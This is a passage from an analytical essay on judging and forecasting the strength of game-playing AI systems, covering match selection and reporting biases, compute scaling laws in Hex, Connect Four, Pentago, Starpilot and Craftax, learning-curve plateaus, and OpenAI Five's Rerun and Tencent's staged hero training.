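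Korzekwa offers three possible explanations for the defeat: the prototype struggled with the camera, it had trained too little (about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa), or AlphaStar had always had such flaws and MaNa needed six games to find one. He thinks the first two are more likely. They imply a weakness that more training could remove, while the third could mean that AlphaStar's eventual strength is more limited. The game does not show which explanation is right, however often the mistake occurred, because the parameters stay fixed during play and a checkpoint that responds badly to a situation will tend to do so each time.

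An error is some evidence of how strong a system can eventually become if it persists after much more training. The same commenter thought the versions of AlphaStar that later played anonymously online made similar mistakes. This is one reader's impression, but it is the right kind of evidence to look for.

Whether practice will help a robot also depends on why it loses points. SlashGear reports that human players scored against Ace mostly with fast topspin shots. A robot may miss fast shots because it predicts them badly or because its arm is too slow, and practice alone can fix only the bad predictions. In December 2025 Ace beat three of four new opponents, but the score alone doesn't show whether Sony had fixed either problem.

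Humans, unlike the checkpoint, can learn during a series. Team Secret lost its first game to OpenAI Five and won the next two, and Shin did the same against KataGo after months of studying the program. This pattern is only weak evidence of adaptation, because if the system's one win in three had fallen at random, it would have come first a third of the time, or half the time in a best-of-three, which ends after two losses. Adaptation also makes the length of a series important. AlphaStar's opponents met a new agent in every game, so they had little chance to use what they had learned. When humans improve sharply against a fixed system, the early games overstate its strength, and the later ones suggest weaknesses that self-play did not fix. Such improvement is better evidence about the system's ceiling than a narrow score is, though only a test against later checkpoints can show whether the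 weaknesses remain.

### Who chooses the match, and who reports it

A system's public matches can be a misleading sample because its developers usually have a lot of influence over whom it plays and when. If they test it against slightly stronger opponents, it will keep losing while it improves. If they wait until it beats everyone in private, it will probably win its first public match. Two systems with the same progress curve could therefore have very different public records.

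In August 2018 OpenAI gave up much of this control. Two months beforehand, it had named the event and the level of the opponents, said that a limited set of heroes would be the only restriction, and warned that it might not succeed. It could not postpone the match when the system proved weaker than hoped. Its opponents depended on who was available. It made the late switch to a single courier because viewers wanted a more realistic game, although it expected the change to weaken the system for a while. The defeats are therefore a fairly unbiased measure of the system's strength that month, and if anything the conditions were unfavourable to it.

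Organisers can also adjust the rules until the result is in doubt. Some analysts thought a human would need a six-stone head start against the best Go programs, and many experts would have considered it a success for Shin to win a single game with a two-stone head start. When a handicap makes a contest close, the score depends on the handicap as much as on the players.

When a challenge has no date, the developer can wait, and a match that is never played cannot count as a loss. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a general-purpose model from his company xAI, play the League of Legends champions T1 in 2026, viewing the screen through a camera and reacting no faster than a human. T1 accepted, but IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported in April 2026 that the two sides had not confirmed a date. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not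 as Good' as Anthropic Rival* still described Grok 5 as a future model when it reported Musk's predictions about it.

Developers also choose which results to publish and when. DeepMind played TLO and MaNa in December 2018 and kept the results secret until late January, when it announced ten wins and lost a live game to MaNa. OpenAI noted that both its own system and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private and then lost in public. Secrecy hid OpenAI Five's private wins for months, but in other cases it makes the developer look better, especially when a team drops a project after a defeat and never tests it again.

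Stopping after a win has a similar effect. A system with an even chance of winning each game will sweep a two-game match a quarter of the time. If its developer can stage up to four such matches and retire it after the first sweep, it has a 68% chance of ending its career on a sweep. OpenAI did retire its system as a competitor after the 2–0 win over OG, but luck cannot explain the whole record, since an evenly matched system has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning 12 games in a row.

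Unlisted defeats are the more serious worry. By the author's calculation, if OpenAI Five had lost four more games to comparable professionals between October and April, Fisher's test comparing that period with the five games in August would still give a probability just below 0.05. With five more losses, the probability would be about 0.12, and the match results alone would no longer be strong evidence that the system had improved.

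## How playing strength grows with training compute

OpenAI Five received about eight times more training compute between its defeats in Vancouver and its win over OG. In August 2018 nobody could have predicted how much stronger this would make it, because a training run of this size was too expensive to repeat. Researchers have since measured the relationship in games small enough to train hundreds of networks. Over a wide range of compute, the rating rises by a roughly constant number of points with each tenfold increase. That number differs between games, which greatly affects how long a weak system needs to catch up.

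### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder by enlarging the board. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. For each board, Jones then picked the strongest checkpoint from any network at each amount of training compute. These checkpoints form the compute frontier.

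The frontier starts flat, because with very little training even the best network plays no better than random. It then climbs by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and flattens again at perfect play. The best networks matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so we know the upper flat part is perfect play. The slope was the same on every board, but each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

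Jones also fitted the law to the small boards alone and used it to predict performance on the larger ones. The error shrank quickly with each board added to the fit, so an easier version of a game can show roughly how much compute a harder version will take. This may not work when the harder version involves new things to learn. Training slowed very little when OpenAI went from five Dota 2 heroes to 18, and OpenAI expected the same for larger pools, but its attempt with up to 25 heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players.

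Compute used during a game can partly replace compute used in training. In Hex, a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated this analysis with two other board games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and each player ends a turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers trained each network six times from different random starting points and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Both frontiers were straight until they approached optimal play, but they rose by only about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the figure for Hex.

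Neumann and Gros do not know why their slopes differ from Jones's. The games were different, but so were the networks, since Neumann and Gros varied only the width while Jones varied width and depth together. Connect Four and Pentago are quite unlike each other and still gave nearly the same slope, which could mean that the training set-up matters more than the game, though two games are too few to be sure.

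### Why the win rate moves late

A steady rise in Elo means that the odds of winning multiply. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain this with a lottery. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, and a single draw decides the game, so a player with three tickets beats a player with one three times out of four. Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale, on which 400 points mean ten times as many tickets. If a system gains s points per tenfold increase in compute C, its odds against an opponent that stays the same grow as

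odds of winning ∝ C^(s/400)

In Hex, the odds of winning grow as training compute raised to the power 500/400, or 1.25. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 18, and twice the compute multiplies them by 2.4, enough to win 70% of games against the less trained network. In Connect Four and Pentago the exponent is 0.55, so doubling the compute gives a win rate of only 59%.

Jones describes the Hex result as winning about two games in three with twice the compute, and compares it to a simple contest suggested by Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with n draws has odds of n to m against a player with m draws. This works out to exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that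 the same rate holds for any method that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. That paper is about the compute a language model spends on solving a problem, not on training. The rate is still a useful comparison for training, because it is what a system would gain if more compute only gave it more tries at finding a good strategy. The rate for Hex is a little above 400 points, and the rates for the other two games are about 200.

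Spectators see wins and losses, which follow a different curve from the rating. Suppose a system starts 800 rating points below a champion of fixed strength and gains 500 points with each tenfold increase in training compute.

| Training compute | Rating compared with the champion | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 800 lower | 1% |
| 2× | 650 lower | 2% |
| 4× | 500 lower | 5% |
| 10× | 300 lower | 15% |
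| 40× | level | 50% |
| 100× | 200 higher | 76% |
| 1,000× | 700 higher | 98% |

The first fourfold increase in compute adds 300 points to the rating, yet the system still loses 19 games in 20. The win rate changes most between 10 and 100 times the original compute, although the rating rises no faster there than before. The win rate is still climbing at 100 times the compute, but beyond 1,000 times it hardly changes because it is close to its limit of 100%. Chess programs passed this point long ago. As Fogelson and colleagues note, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so games against humans can no longer show which of two strong programs is better.

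*More on Dota 2* (2017) shows a similar pattern for OpenAI's earlier one-against-one Dota 2 bot, whose TrueSkill rating rose in nearly a straight line over several months. In May 2017 a tester from roughly the bottom fifth of players reported that he was improving faster than the bot. By the end of June it was winning most of its games against someone a little above the middle of the ranking. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional from the top 0.01%, and a month later it won eight of nine games against three very strong players, two of them active professionals. It then beat one of the top professionals 10–0. The gain per unit of compute can't be read from this line, because it plots rating against calendar time and the team was adding features and changing the algorithm as well as the scale. Still, a steady rise in rating can look like a sudden breakthrough to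 people who watch only the matches.

### How much compute it takes to catch a champion

Turning the law around gives the extra training needed to close a gap of G points:

compute multiple = 10^(G/s)

At the Hex slope, closing a 200-point gap takes about 2.5 times (10^0.4) the compute, and closing an 800-point gap takes about 40 times (10^1.6). The second gap is four times as large, but its compute multiple is about 16 times as large, and that multiple depends as much on the slope as on the gap.

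| Elo points per tenfold increase | To close 200 points | To close 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (Hex) | 2.5× | 40× |
| 400 (more tries only) | 3.2× | 100× |
| 220 (Connect Four and Pentago) | 8× | 4,300× |

A system 200 points behind wins about one game in four, and at any of the three slopes a well-funded developer could plausibly afford the extra training compute needed to catch up. Closing an 800-point gap could take one larger training run or many years of cheaper hardware and better methods, depending on the slope.

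A few lost games also leave the size of the gap very uncertain. The five games OpenAI Five played in August 2018, starting with the Team Secret series, were consistent with a rating anywhere from 920 points below its opponents to 160 above. At the Hex slope, it would have needed anywhere from no extra compute to 70 times as much to match them. The calculation also assumes that the line continues up to the champion's level, which researchers could check in the small board games only because they knew what perfect play was.

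### Games without an opponent

Many experiments on learning systems use single-player games, where the natural measure of success is the score, or reward. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, show why score makes a poor progress curve. In the space shooter Starpilot, the player gets one point for every enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 doesn't take much more. The scoring rules therefore create slow and fast stretches in a plot of score against compute. Someone who saw only a slow stretch could mistake it for the system's limit.

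Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute any network in the family needs to reach that score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10^15 operations, every network that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. This makes the frontier a straight line by definition. The researchers could then study other relationships, such as how large a network should be for a given amount of compute, but intrinsic performance can't be used to forecast a score that no network has reached yet.

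They could use TrueSkill for the one-against-one version of Dota 2 because that game has an opponent. The rating followed their law fairly well, except at the highest levels, where it fell below it. They suspect that this family of networks has a maximum rating, but they had too few measurements near the top to estimate it.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use Elo ratings in games without an opponent. Every trained agent played the same fixed set of levels, and each level counted as a contest between two agents, won by the one with the higher score. The researchers calculated ratings from these results, setting the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. The study used this method for Starpilot and for Craftax, a much harder game of exploration and fighting.

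The study also tests forecasting unusually strictly, because the researchers fitted the law at small budgets and then trained much larger agents to check it. At each budget from 10^15 to 10^17 operations, they trained networks of several sizes, ten times each, and estimated the rating of the best size. The fitted lines rose by 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the figure for Connect Four and Pentago. They then extended the lines to budgets 10 and 100 times the largest used in the fit.

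| Game | Training compute | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Prediction was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 41 too high |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,392 | 1,312 | 80 too high |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 45 too low |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | 81 too high |

An error of 80 points means that the predicted agent would have beaten the real one in 61% of games instead of half. That is a good forecast for a hundredfold increase. It is less impressive in terms of compute, because gaining 80 points at these slopes takes slightly more than twice the training. A developer relying on the law to reach a certain level would therefore have budgeted less than half the compute needed.

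Mean reward did much worse. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the results at small budgets well but predicted those at larger budgets poorly. In Craftax, it didn't fit even the small-budget results, and the error at 10^18 was very large.

The researchers also used smaller experiments to choose the network size and the main training settings for the large runs. At 10^18 operations, the recommended size scored 8 points below the best size they tried in Starpilot and 25 below in Craftax. At 10^19 they trained only the recommended size, so a poor choice of size may explain part of the shortfall. Even with the recommended size at both budgets, the last tenfold increase added 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax, about half of what the line predicted. The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten, or the settings may no longer suit the scale, and one measurement is not enough to tell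 which.

Even a correct Elo forecast is little help in predicting what an agent will be able to do. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the game's standard benchmark, and nobody could have worked out that score from its Elo rating. The best published result had been 20.6%, though that earlier system trained on 4 billion frames of the game, compared with 135 billion for the largest agent.

### A reversal in Craftax

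At still smaller budgets, Zheng and colleagues found an exception in Craftax to the usual pattern of larger networks pulling ahead as the budget grows. The larger of two networks was better at 10^14 operations, the smaller was better at 3 × 10^14, and the larger was better again by 10^15.

Their explanation starts with the layout of the game. On most levels the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies before it can go down to the next one. On the first level the way into the dungeon is open from the start, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents therefore learn to fight first. When they later learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, they stop fighting, even though fighting would still earn some. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra network capacity. The smaller network uses less compute per step, so it gets more practice from the same total compute,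 and during the switch this helps more than the larger network's extra capacity.

The researchers call this a conjecture, but the agents' records support it. Up to 10^14 operations, the agents rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10^14, they entered it and avoided fights. Anyone judging the agents by their fighting would have seen them get worse as they were learning something more valuable.

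Earlier researchers called this kind of problem ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward hinders learning from another. Whether it happens depends on how the game distributes its rewards and probably also on the learning algorithm, and Zheng and colleagues tested only one algorithm. They therefore doubt that a single law applies to every environment. Their line fit the Craftax results well partly because they fitted performance only from 10^15 operations upward, after the reversal. A forecaster with data only from the smaller budgets could not have known that the reversal was temporary.

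### The best of many runs, and a single run

The scaling laws for Hex, Connect Four, Pentago, Starpilot and Craftax all describe the best result at each budget, chosen from many training runs. A developer preparing for a match usually has only one run, and its curve has a different shape. In Jones's experiments, each run roughly followed an S-curve, from random play through a steep climb to a plateau. Larger networks started climbing later than small ones but reached higher plateaus. The best results lie along the top of all these curves, so they can keep rising in a straight line even though each run levels off.

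A run that is levelling off is weak evidence that the method has reached its limit, because a larger network trained in the same way may keep improving. A developer with enough money can switch to a larger network, as OpenAI did after its losses in Vancouver.

The opposite mistake is to apply the frontier's slope to a single run. A frontier of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute assumes that the developer picks the right network size for each budget. With a fixed network, ten times more training may bring a much smaller gain, though often still some. Neumann and Gros found that their agents continued to improve significantly after the point where a larger network would have made better use of the compute.

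Hilton and colleagues measured the frontier using checkpoints from different moments of the same runs instead of training a separate run for each budget. They warn that this can distort the slope, because the best learning-rate schedule depends on the length of the run. They also had to leave out the beginning of training, when the law did not yet hold. A curve measured only in the first days of a project is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, even if it looks smooth.

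### Estimating a ceiling early

The best evidence about forecasting a single run comes from language models. In the type of training concerned, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the algorithm makes successful kinds of attempts more probable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on such runs. They describe the share of test problems solved with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

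share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. In the largest test, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. The estimated ceiling was 0.645. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

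An estimate of a system's ceiling made halfway through training depends a lot on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a power law, which researchers normally use for the earlier stages of language-model training, to the same run. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the estimate fell to 0.74, and it was right only when they fitted a later stretch, from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The rest of the run showed that the sigmoid was the better choice, but a forecaster who has only the first half must choose a formula without that evidence.

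*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether early progress reveals a ceiling. The researchers fitted a sigmoid, which levels off, and a straight line, which does not, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The paper's mathematical explanation is that, under simplified assumptions, both formulas approximate the same learning process well over a limited range. Measuring the early stretch more precisely would therefore not help much, because the information about the ceiling only appears once the curve has begun to bend.

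A ceiling estimated this way is also specific to the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing the model to write longer solutions slowed its progress at first but raised its ceiling. Some of their less stable recipes got worse with more training, and the fitted curve was of little use for those. A developer whose game system seems to be approaching a ceiling may likewise be able to raise it with a fairly small technical change.

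A sigmoid fitted to match results can also mislead forecasters about a system's eventual strength. If a system's Elo rises by s points with each tenfold increase in compute, its win rate against a fixed champion follows the formula above, with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = s/400. C_mid is then the compute at which the system equals the champion in strength. The fitted ceiling of 100% is only the highest possible win rate, and the system could still be far from the limit of its strength. To estimate that limit, a forecaster needs ratings against opponents that improve along with the system.

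### OpenAI Five's gain per unit of compute

OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with these laws. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG used eight times the training compute of the August 2018 version and won 99.9% of its games against it. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 1,200 Elo points, and an eightfold increase is 0.9 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. This gives about 1,330 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, well over twice the slope in Hex.

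Rounding matters little here, since any win rate from 99.85% to 99.95% would appear as 99.9%, and this range corresponds to between 1,130 and 1,320 points. The newer rules used in those games matter more, and OpenAI says they favoured the later version. Berner and colleagues give a similar warning about their TrueSkill curve, for which all the checkpoints played under the final rules. The curve bends at around 600 petaflop/s-days, and they attribute this partly to a major game update and a new action that became available to the network at about that time. The earlier checkpoints therefore looked weaker partly because they were unfamiliar with these changes.

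The most serious objection is that the team kept changing the system. Berner and colleagues performed more than 20 "surgeries", in which they altered the network or the game and continued training from the existing parameters. They also retrained a system from scratch using 150 petaflop/s-days. It won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG, which puts it at least 680 points higher. The August version had used around 100 petaflop/s-days, an eighth of the total that OpenAI reported. If we can add these rating differences, the retrained system was almost 1,900 points stronger than the August version with only one and a half times the training. That is more than extra compute could plausibly explain, so most of the gain must have come from better code, a larger network and practice under the right rules from the beginning.

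The 1,330 points therefore combine the effects of everything OpenAI did in those eight months, expressed per unit of compute. They don't measure how much OpenAI Five would have gained from continuing the August training with eight times the compute. The slopes from the smaller games allow a rough estimate, though nobody had measured them in 2018. Suppose OpenAI Five was winning 20% of its games against professionals in August, which puts it 240 points behind. At the Hex slope, eight times the compute would add about 450 points and raise the win rate to 77%. At the slope of Connect Four and Pentago, it would add about 200 points, and the system would still lose slightly more often than it won.

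OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games from October onwards, which is compatible with a true win rate of 74% or more. That barely fits the Hex forecast, and the system played most of those games before it had received the full eightfold increase.

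## Plateaus, slow starts and curves that cross

The estimates of what eight times the compute would have done for OpenAI Five assume that a system's rating keeps rising at a steady rate. A real training run can stall for weeks and then improve again, or stall for good, and a slow learner can overtake a system that started well. If overtaking is common, a system's early rank is a poor predictor of its final rank. Machine-learning researchers have measured how often overtaking happens because they can save a great deal of computing by assuming that early ranks will hold.

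### Betting on early rank

Before a large training run, developers compare many variants of a system, which may differ in learning rate or network size. Training every variant to the end would take too much computing. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommend successive halving, which trains all the variants briefly, drops the worse half, trains the others for longer, and repeats until one is left. If a team has eight variants of a game-playing system and 240 hours of computing, the procedure spends 80 hours on each of three rounds.

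| Round | Variants in training | Extra hours for each | Total hours for each | Variants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 | 1 |

The winner has had 70 hours of training, compared with 30 if the team had divided the time equally. But suppose one variant ranks fifth after ten hours and would have ranked first after 70. The team drops it in the first round and never learns of the mistake, because it doesn't train that variant further.

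Jamieson and Talwalkar show when it is safe to assume that the variant now ahead will finish ahead. Suppose two variants will end up 200 rating points apart. Once each stays within 100 points of its own final rating, the leader will finish ahead. But nobody knows in advance what the final ratings will be or how quickly each variant will approach them. Without an assumption about that speed, early results can neither confirm nor rule out that a given variant will turn out best.

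The team also has to decide how early to start dropping variants. With a fixed budget it can try many variants briefly or a few for longer, and the right choice depends on how soon the good ones pull ahead. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids the choice by running successive halving several times, starting with a different number of variants each time. By default it keeps the best third in each round. If the longest allowed training is 81 units, one run starts 81 variants with one unit each, while another trains five variants for the full 81 units and drops none early. A slow starter can win the second kind of run if it is among the five. Hyperband found good settings 5 to 30 times faster than popular alternatives that choose new variants by modelling earlier results, which suggests that dropping variants by early rank often works well.

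Successive halving can also fail badly when learning curves cross often. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested it on two groups of five learning methods, one whose curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do. In the first group, it nearly always picked the best method or the runner-up. In the second, when it started with only 16 training examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases, compared with 60% for picking one of the five at random. The results were much better when it started with 59 examples. The researchers chose the groups to show the contrast, so 80% is close to a worst case.

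Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, found the opposite for one simple type of neural network. They trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings for a single epoch (one pass through the training data), then fully trained only the best three. This often reduced final performance little or not at all, and more elaborate rules for dropping networks added almost no benefit. The researchers had expected more trouble from short-horizon bias, the tendency of such rules to throw out slow starters.

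The two results are compatible. Egele and colleagues compared versions of the same kind of network, kept three finalists and needed only a good result. Yan and colleagues compared quite different methods and counted how often the procedure found one of the top two. Early rank is probably a better guide when a developer compares two versions of one game system than when spectators compare two systems built in different ways.

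### How often learning curves cross, dip or flatten

Researchers have collected thousands of learning curves for classification, the task of sorting examples into categories. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews this work and concludes that no single formula describes all the shapes. In one study it cites, the curves of two common methods, logistic regression and decision trees, crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, was better with few examples, but decision trees overtook it as the number of examples grew. Another study compared logistic regression with a still simpler method and found crossings on 7 of 15 datasets. The true shares may be higher, since some curves cross only with more examples than the dataset contains.

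Individual curves can be irregular too. In 2022, "LCDB 1.0", which introduced a large database of learning curves, concluded that the large majority were well-behaved, meaning that the error kept falling as the data grew, by smaller and smaller amounts. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the database with four times as many measurements per curve and a stricter statistical test. The table gives their results for 72 carefully chosen datasets, before any rescaling of the inputs. A curve can fall into more than one category.

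| Shape | What happens as the training data grow | Share of curves |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-behaved | the error rises somewhere, or the gains do not steadily shrink | 14.3% |
| Dipping | the error ends higher than it was earlier | 7.1% |
| Peaking | the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again | 4.4% |
| Flat | the error hardly changes at all | 5.9% |

The test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, so the figure for peaking may be mostly noise. The total of 14.3% is well above that level, and the same test gave 8.1% for the older database. Yan and colleagues warn that some curves that appear to dip might recover with a larger dataset. A forecaster looking at a game system in decline faces the same uncertainty about whether it will recover.

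A few methods produced most of the ill-behaved curves. One older type of classifier had them on 65% of the datasets, compared with less than 2% for methods that combine many decision trees. Small neural networks had them on 29%, but this fell to 7% when the researchers put all the inputs on a common scale. Some of the peaks came from the software, which divided the data into batches and sometimes left only one or two examples for the last batch, which was enough to disrupt training. A better set-up removed this problem.

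Some curves also stay flat for a long time and then improve suddenly. The clearest cases that Viering and Loog describe are theoretical and involve very simple networks whose parameters can take only two values. Such a network does no better than guessing until it has roughly as many examples as inputs, and then it jumps to a useful level. Theorists expect more gradual changes in practice. Yan and colleagues found some abrupt jumps on real data, all in small neural networks, but these too disappeared when they rescaled the inputs.

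None of these percentages applies directly to game-playing systems. The curves plot error against the amount of training data, not strength against compute or time. Each point comes from a separate training run on a larger dataset, so a worse result at one point does not mean that a system got worse during training. In self-play, the system also produces its own data, which change as it improves.

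Progress curves crossed in OpenAI's Dota project. A setting called team spirit controlled how much weight each hero gave to its team's rewards compared with its own. Berner and colleagues trained otherwise identical systems with different values of this setting. Completely selfish heroes did best at the very start, but systems with a value of 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. If the researchers had used successive halving in the first days, they might have kept the selfish version. They expected full team spirit to be best in the long run, because a team wins or loses together. These runs were too short to test that, but the final OpenAI Five used full team spirit.

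### Rerun: a plateau that belonged to one run

After a major change to the game or the network, a team normally restarts training from random parameters. OpenAI used surgery instead, so that OpenAI Five could keep its existing skill.

In the simplest case, adding a new input, the team set the new connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first played exactly as before and learned to use the new information in later training. When the team doubled the network's memory in August 2018, it had to give the new connections small random values, because with zeros the added units would all have stayed identical. The team introduced new game features gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from none to all. When it instead gave the network immediate full control over buying back dead heroes, the network made these decisions worse than the old script had. The system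 then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused the option, and its strength dropped.

Surgery saved a lot of time. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of 20 major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40, though they say they would then have made fewer changes. But surgery may also have limited the system's strength. After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final rules, code and network design. Rerun trained from 18 May to 12 July 2019, used about 20% of the original's compute, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

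Rerun used the same learning algorithm and network design as the old run but became stronger, so the method could go beyond the level at which the old run had plateaued. The team stopped Rerun once it had shown that the final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's strength. Its rating was still rising, and the team had not yet made the last planned changes to the settings, so we don't know how strong it could have become.

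It is less clear why OpenAI Five got stuck. Surgery could add parts to the network but could not easily remove them, so parts from abandoned experiments remained. One team member discovered by accident that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the system win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because it raised the win rate but left the score for kills, gold and other intermediate goals about the same. The gain is only 35 Elo points, far too little to explain Rerun's lead of at least 680. Other possible causes are habits learned under older rules and months of experiments with the settings. OpenAI Five's final learning rate was also one fifth of the lowest that Rerun used, which could have slowed its learning. OpenAI did not test these explanations separately.

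Rerun's progress shows how easily slower improvement can be mistaken for a plateau. Its TrueSkill rating rose from 0 to 210 in the first 13 days and to 232 in the following week. Over the next 13 days it gained only 13 points, which would look almost flat on a graph of the whole run. Yet with a 13-point lead, the system would be expected to beat its version from 13 days earlier in about 90% of games. The team then reduced a bonus that encouraged the system to try varied actions, and the system gained another 13 points in nine days.

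### The trial with up to 25 heroes

OpenAI had less success training with up to 25 heroes. After several weeks, the system had reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI said it had not had time to find the cause, but believed the problem was solvable. It suggested that the network was too small, that the larger pool of heroes needed a better way of choosing opponents for training games, or that new heroes needed longer to catch up with those the system already played well.

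Someone who saw only this trial could not have told whether the system was improving slowly or nearing its limit. The result shows that a deadline can matter as much as a limit. If the question is whether a system will beat professionals by April, the answer is no for a system that would not beat them until August.

Training had slowed only slightly when the pool grew from 5 to 18 heroes, which gave OpenAI reason for optimism. Berner and colleagues later trained new systems from scratch with pools of different sizes, and early in training the system with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than the one with 17. They inferred that a system with the larger pool might reach a similar level to Rerun with about 20% more training, but warned that the slowdown could get worse later.

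There are two more reasons for caution about that estimate. First, to compare the systems fairly, the researchers tested them all in games with the same five heroes, so the experiment measured how much the extra heroes held back play with those five, not how well the system played the other 75. Second, the experiment introduced all the heroes at once, when none had an advantage, whereas the 25-hero trial seems to have added new heroes to a system that had already practised with the old ones. If OpenAI's third suggestion is correct, that difference could explain why the trial went so much worse.

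### Forty heroes in stages

Tencent faced a similar obstacle in Honor of Kings and overcame it by changing the order of training. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two methods on the same hardware, 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPU cores. The baseline followed OpenAI's approach and trained from the start on random line-ups drawn from the whole hero pool. Forty heroes allow about 214 billion match-ups between two teams of five, compared with 4.9 million for 17 heroes, so the system rarely saw the same one twice.

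Tencent's alternative had three stages:

1. The team divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. In each group, a small network learned a single match-up, five fixed heroes against the other five. The team used records of human games to choose evenly matched sides.
2. One larger network learned from these four teachers. It played the same fixed match-ups, and training moved its choices of action and its predictions of reward towards those of the teachers.
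3. The larger network then continued with ordinary self-play, using random line-ups from the whole pool.

The team moved on to the next stage when the Elo rating stopped rising. In effect, it treated each plateau as a sign that the system had learned what it could from the current exercise.

| Heroes | Method | Hours in stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random line-ups throughout | none, none, 192 | 192 hours | reached the target |
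| 20 | Staged | 72, 48, 24 | 144 hours | reached the target |
| 40 | Random line-ups throughout | none, none, over 480 | over 480 hours | still 400 Elo points short |
| 40 | Staged | 144, 48, 144 | 336 hours | reached the target |

The target was the strength of a system trained with only ten heroes, which the team knew played at a professional level. A system rated 400 points below the target would win about one game in eleven against it.

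With 20 heroes, the baseline needed a third more training time than the staged method to reach the same strength. With 40 heroes, the baseline was still far behind after training for more than 40% longer than the staged method needed. A forecaster who had seen only the 20-hero results would have expected the baseline to be just somewhat slower with 40. The finished 40-hero system won nearly all its matches against professionals.

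This is good evidence that some obstacles are easier to overcome with a new training method than with more compute, but it doesn't prove that compute alone would have failed. Tencent describes the baseline's result as very slow or no convergence, so more compute might or might not have been enough. The comparison also appears to rest on one run of each method, by a team that wanted its own to succeed. Tencent cites OpenAI's 25-hero trial as a case of learning collapse, although OpenAI had reported that its system was still improving. Nobody tried Tencent's stages on Dota 2, so we don't know whether they would have solved OpenAI's problem.

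Tencent's new method kept self-play and a learning algorithm closely related to OpenAI's, and mainly changed the order in which the system was trained on the material. So even if critics are right that more of the same training won't help a stalled system, it may not need the fundamentally different approach they call for.

### Testing whether a plateau is a ceiling

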